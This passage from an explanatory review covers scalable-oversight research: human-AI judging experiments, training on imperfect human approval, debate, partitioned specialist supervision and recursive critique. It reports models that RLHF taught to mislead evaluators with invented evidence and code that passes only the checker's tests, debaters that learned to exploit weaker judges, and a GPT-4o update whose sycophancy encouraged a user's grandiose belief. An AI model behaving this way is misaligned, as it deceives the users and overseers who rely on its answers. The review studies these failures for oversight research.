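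The other figures suggest a different explanation: the later experiments probably used AI that was weaker relative to their participants, and therefore easier to beat. Between 2020 and 2022, the pairs' advantage over people alone hardly changed (0.64 and 0.58), but their result against the AI alone went from −0.21 to +0.82. The same comparison between shallow models and deep learning points the same way. For non-experts using a much stronger model, the −0.54 is probably the more relevant figure, though it comes from systems whose users rarely had to work out the right question to ask.

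## What the experiments imply for supervising more knowledgeable systems

Unlike a participant's judgment in these experiments, which affects only her score, a supervisor's judgment can shape the AI itself. Developers train models on people's ratings, most commonly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in use, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept its answer. In both cases, approval is useful only to the extent that people approve right answers more often than wrong ones.

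Recchia and colleagues' chat participants accepted about 82% of the AI's right answers and up to 62.5% of its wrong ones. As a rough estimate, if a model is right 75% of the time and people approve its answers at these rates, about 80% of the approved answers will be right, only five percentage points more than without checking.

More worryingly, training a model on approval would reward it more for making its wrong answers convincing than for a large improvement in accuracy. If the model's accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, its approval rate would rise by about two points. If its accuracy stayed at 75% but its wrong answers became as convincing as its right ones, approval would rise by about five points.

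A weak signal can still be useful if raters' mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out over thousands of ratings. But if most raters have the same misconception, collecting more ratings only makes the model learn it more reliably.

### Two readings of the 2022 result

Bowman and colleagues found their experiment encouraging because people had got fairly reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it, comparing its replies and applying their own judgment. The researchers suggested that developers could use such answers to improve the model, and that more sophisticated methods might do better than plain conversation. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the gains came partly from what people already knew.

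If people outperform the AI because they question it, they should do so even on questions they know nothing about, and should continue to do so with stronger models. If they outperform it because of their prior knowledge, the gains should come mostly from questions they could already answer, and should shrink as models improve. Researchers could test these explanations by recording people's answers before the conversation and giving them models of different strengths for the same questions.

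Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment did the first part, and its participants scored lower than the AI alone. They answered only four questions each, but lack of practice probably doesn't explain the result, since the 2022 participants barely improved over 100 questions.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also recorded people's beliefs first. Each participant chose between two claims about a little-known technology, such as mirror life. When a single AI adviser then argued for a claim that the researchers had assigned to it, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, so hearing its case did nothing to help people find the truth. (Debate between two AIs, another proposal, raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, though the two groups' final scores are too close to rule out chance.)

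The QuALITY result, where participants could check the model's claims against the story, is still the best support for the hopeful reading. Supervision may therefore work where laypeople can understand the evidence once someone points to it, but in much of organic chemistry they can't.

### How real supervision differs

Unlike the participants, real supervisors can spend weeks on a decision, run tests, consult specialists and retrain the model. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers didn't beat the AI's score even with more time and web access, but 20 minutes of searching is much less useful than a week in a laboratory. Combining several people's judgments can also help. In Carro and colleagues' study, weighted voting among several people who had read a debate raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

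Supervisors may also learn later whether a decision was right. This matters because the students in Jones and colleagues' study became warier of a misleading assistant only when told the right answers. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated hindsight to reduce the harm that can come from training on immediate human feedback. But real feedback may arrive only after an error has done damage, and some errors are never discovered.

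In other ways, the experiments are too easy. Most of their models made ordinary mistakes. Developers had trained several of the models on human ratings, but not to persuade these participants on these questions. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which people and models judging an assigned adviser's case agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made their judgments less accurate.

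Real tasks may also have no answer key. Without one, a supervisor reviewing a research plan can't count the good suggestions she rejected or the bad ones she accepted, so she can't use the formula for joint accuracy to tell whether her involvement helps. She could practice on questions with known answers, but her results might not carry over to a stronger system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

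### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when developers train a model on imperfect approval. They used programming problems and QuALITY questions about stories, with the questions reduced to two options. For the questions, they trained one model on predicted ratings of arguments about these questions and another on predicted ratings of general chatbot replies. For the programming problems, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

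People then judged 250 answers from before and after each kind of training. The 35 people who judged the story answers had three minutes per question and could read the passage. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
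| Stories, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first case, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. One program from a trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program.

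*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later traced much of this to what they consider major bugs. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards didn't see the stories at all. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

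Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or correct the other two set-ups. The programming result may be more robust, although about a third of those problems were also cut off.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as realistic because human raters can't read everything either. That reasonably justifies a reward based on incomplete checking, but not hiding the story from the model being trained. A system that knows more than its supervisor can tell the truth, whereas Wen and colleagues' story model mostly lacked the information to do so. Their human results show how badly people can judge persuasive answers they have little time to check, but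 they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that training on users' feedback has already caused the problem in commercial systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic (it told users what they wanted to hear). When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model encouraged the idea. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how preferences in the rating data can lead to such changes. This kind of flattery is easy to notice, unlike a wrong step in a chemical synthesis.

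Later training experiments with AI judges have had mixed results. In one experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weaker model judging them. In another, debate training reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method.

### Guessing which answer the AI prefers

A good method of supervision may still fail if the judge can guess the AI's view. Recchia and colleagues argue that, ideally, a judge would have no prior opinion and wouldn't know which answer the AI favors. In practice, she may see the AI's answer before she starts, or be able to guess it. She may also assume that the AI is highly competent because someone is paying her to evaluate it.

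Suppose a layperson judges a chemistry debate between two copies of an AI that is right 96% of the time, and she knows which side the AI would choose on its own. Before she hears any arguments, the odds in favor of that side are 24 to 1. She should choose the other side only if the arguments she hears would be more than 24 times as likely if the AI were wrong as if it were right. She will seldom find evidence that strong, so she will nearly always pick the side the AI would choose, and the debate will make almost no difference to her decision.

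This is reasonable if the 96% applies to the question in front of her, but she may also trust the AI on questions where it doesn't. For example, an AI's record in chemistry is weak evidence of whether it has honestly reported a flaw in its own code. Confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues suspected in their web research experiment, could then make the problem worse.

Many debate experiments can't measure this effect because the researchers assign the sides, so judges have no reason to think that the AI prefers either one. Recchia and colleagues let participants learn the AI's own answer, but they didn't randomly assign a group to go without it. A direct test would show everyone the same debates, tell half of the judges which side the AI prefers, and compare how often the two groups catch its errors. If the groups differ, hiding the AI's preference might help, but judges would also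 lose useful information when the AI is right.

### Asking specialists only what they can rule out

A supervisor who can't pick the right answer may still know that one option is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on this idea. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the illness isn't a heart disease. For each question, the researchers would pick one option at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the researchers can compare the ruled-out option with the AI's answer.

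The AI's accuracy can be worked out from how often it picks a ruled-out option. With four options, the ruled-out one is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. Whenever the AI is wrong, it therefore has a one in three chance of having picked that option, even if it has a favorite wrong answer. If its accuracy is *A*, it picks ruled-out options at a rate of

*p* = (1 − *A*)/3, which gives *A* = 1 − 3*p*

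Suppose the AI picks the ruled-out option on 30 of 300 four-option questions. Then *p* is 10% and its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3*p*, or 70%. An AI with 70% accuracy would get 90 of the 300 wrong, and a third of those errors, 30, would be on the ruled-out option. With *K* options, the 3 becomes *K* − 1. Yin and colleagues write the same formula as *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), where *q* is the share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out option. With four options and *q* at 90%, this is 2.7 − 2, which is also 70%.

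The estimate is less precise when researchers have ruled-out options instead of right answers. In this example, its standard error is 5.2 points, compared with 2.6 points if they had the right answers to the same number of questions. They would need about 1,157 ruled-out options to match the precision of 300 right answers.

The formula worked in simulations with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On 120 GPQA questions per run, the average estimate was 59.2%, compared with 59.5% using the full answer key. The close agreement was partly luck, because a single run had a standard error of about nine points. On a medical exam with 300 questions per run, both figures were 92.7%.

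Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options as a signal to guide an automatic search for better ways of organizing AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests, but the researchers tried two versions of the signal and reported whichever did better.

No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from existing answer keys, so the tests show that the arithmetic works but not that people can supply the judgments. Even occasional mistakes by specialists would matter. If they wrongly ruled out the correct option one time in ten when asked about it, and made no other mistakes, an AI with a true accuracy of 95% would appear to have 86%, because it would lose credit for some correct answers.

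The method also needs options that belong to different fields. It suits a choice between a heart disease and a cancer, but not the invented chemistry question about whether a product has 5, 6, 7 or 8 kinds of carbon atom. Those options all belong to the same field, and anyone who could rule one out could probably answer the question. The method also estimates average accuracy, so it doesn't tell a supervisor which of the AI's answers to accept.

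### Judging critiques of critiques

*Recursive critique* gives the supervisor something easier to judge than the original answer. A long proof is hard to check, but a critique that identifies which step fails may be easier to check, and choosing between two assessments of that critique may be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea, first with people judging other people's work.

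Two people answered a question. A critic read both answers and gave their own answer with reasons. Someone at the next level then read two such critiques and the original answers, and chose an answer. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and each of the five tests had 64 multiple-choice questions.

| Test | One answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
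| English exam | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because a critique of critiques uses five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgment. Compared with letting five people vote, the gain is 1.6 to 8.8 points. On 64 questions, 1.6 points is one question. The gain is positive on all five tests, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the rise from the first column suggests. A further level of critique, tried on two tests, raised the English score to 67.2% and the mathematics score to 93.8%.

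People then judged answers and critiques written by two versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The questions were harder this time, and the models did better on them than people did alone.

| Test and model | Person alone | AI's first answers | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
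| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In ten of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging. The average lead was about four points, or fewer than three questions. Adding levels of critique didn't consistently help. In three of the four rows, people did worse with critiques of critiques than with critiques. On the English test, the AI did better than people in two of the four cases where both judged the same kind of material.

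Wen, Lou and colleagues removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which made the task easier. The model's answers to the remaining questions varied, so two answers would often disagree and alert the reader to a problem. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, comparing two answers won't reveal the error, and the model's critiques may well support it.

The tests with AI judges show how serious this could be. When one of two answers was right, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it found the right answer only 1.1% of the time. People might do better, but the human experiments don't report that case separately. Those experiments also used school and language exams, in subjects participants knew something about. Whether laypeople could judge critiques of a graduate-level chemistry answer is still untested.
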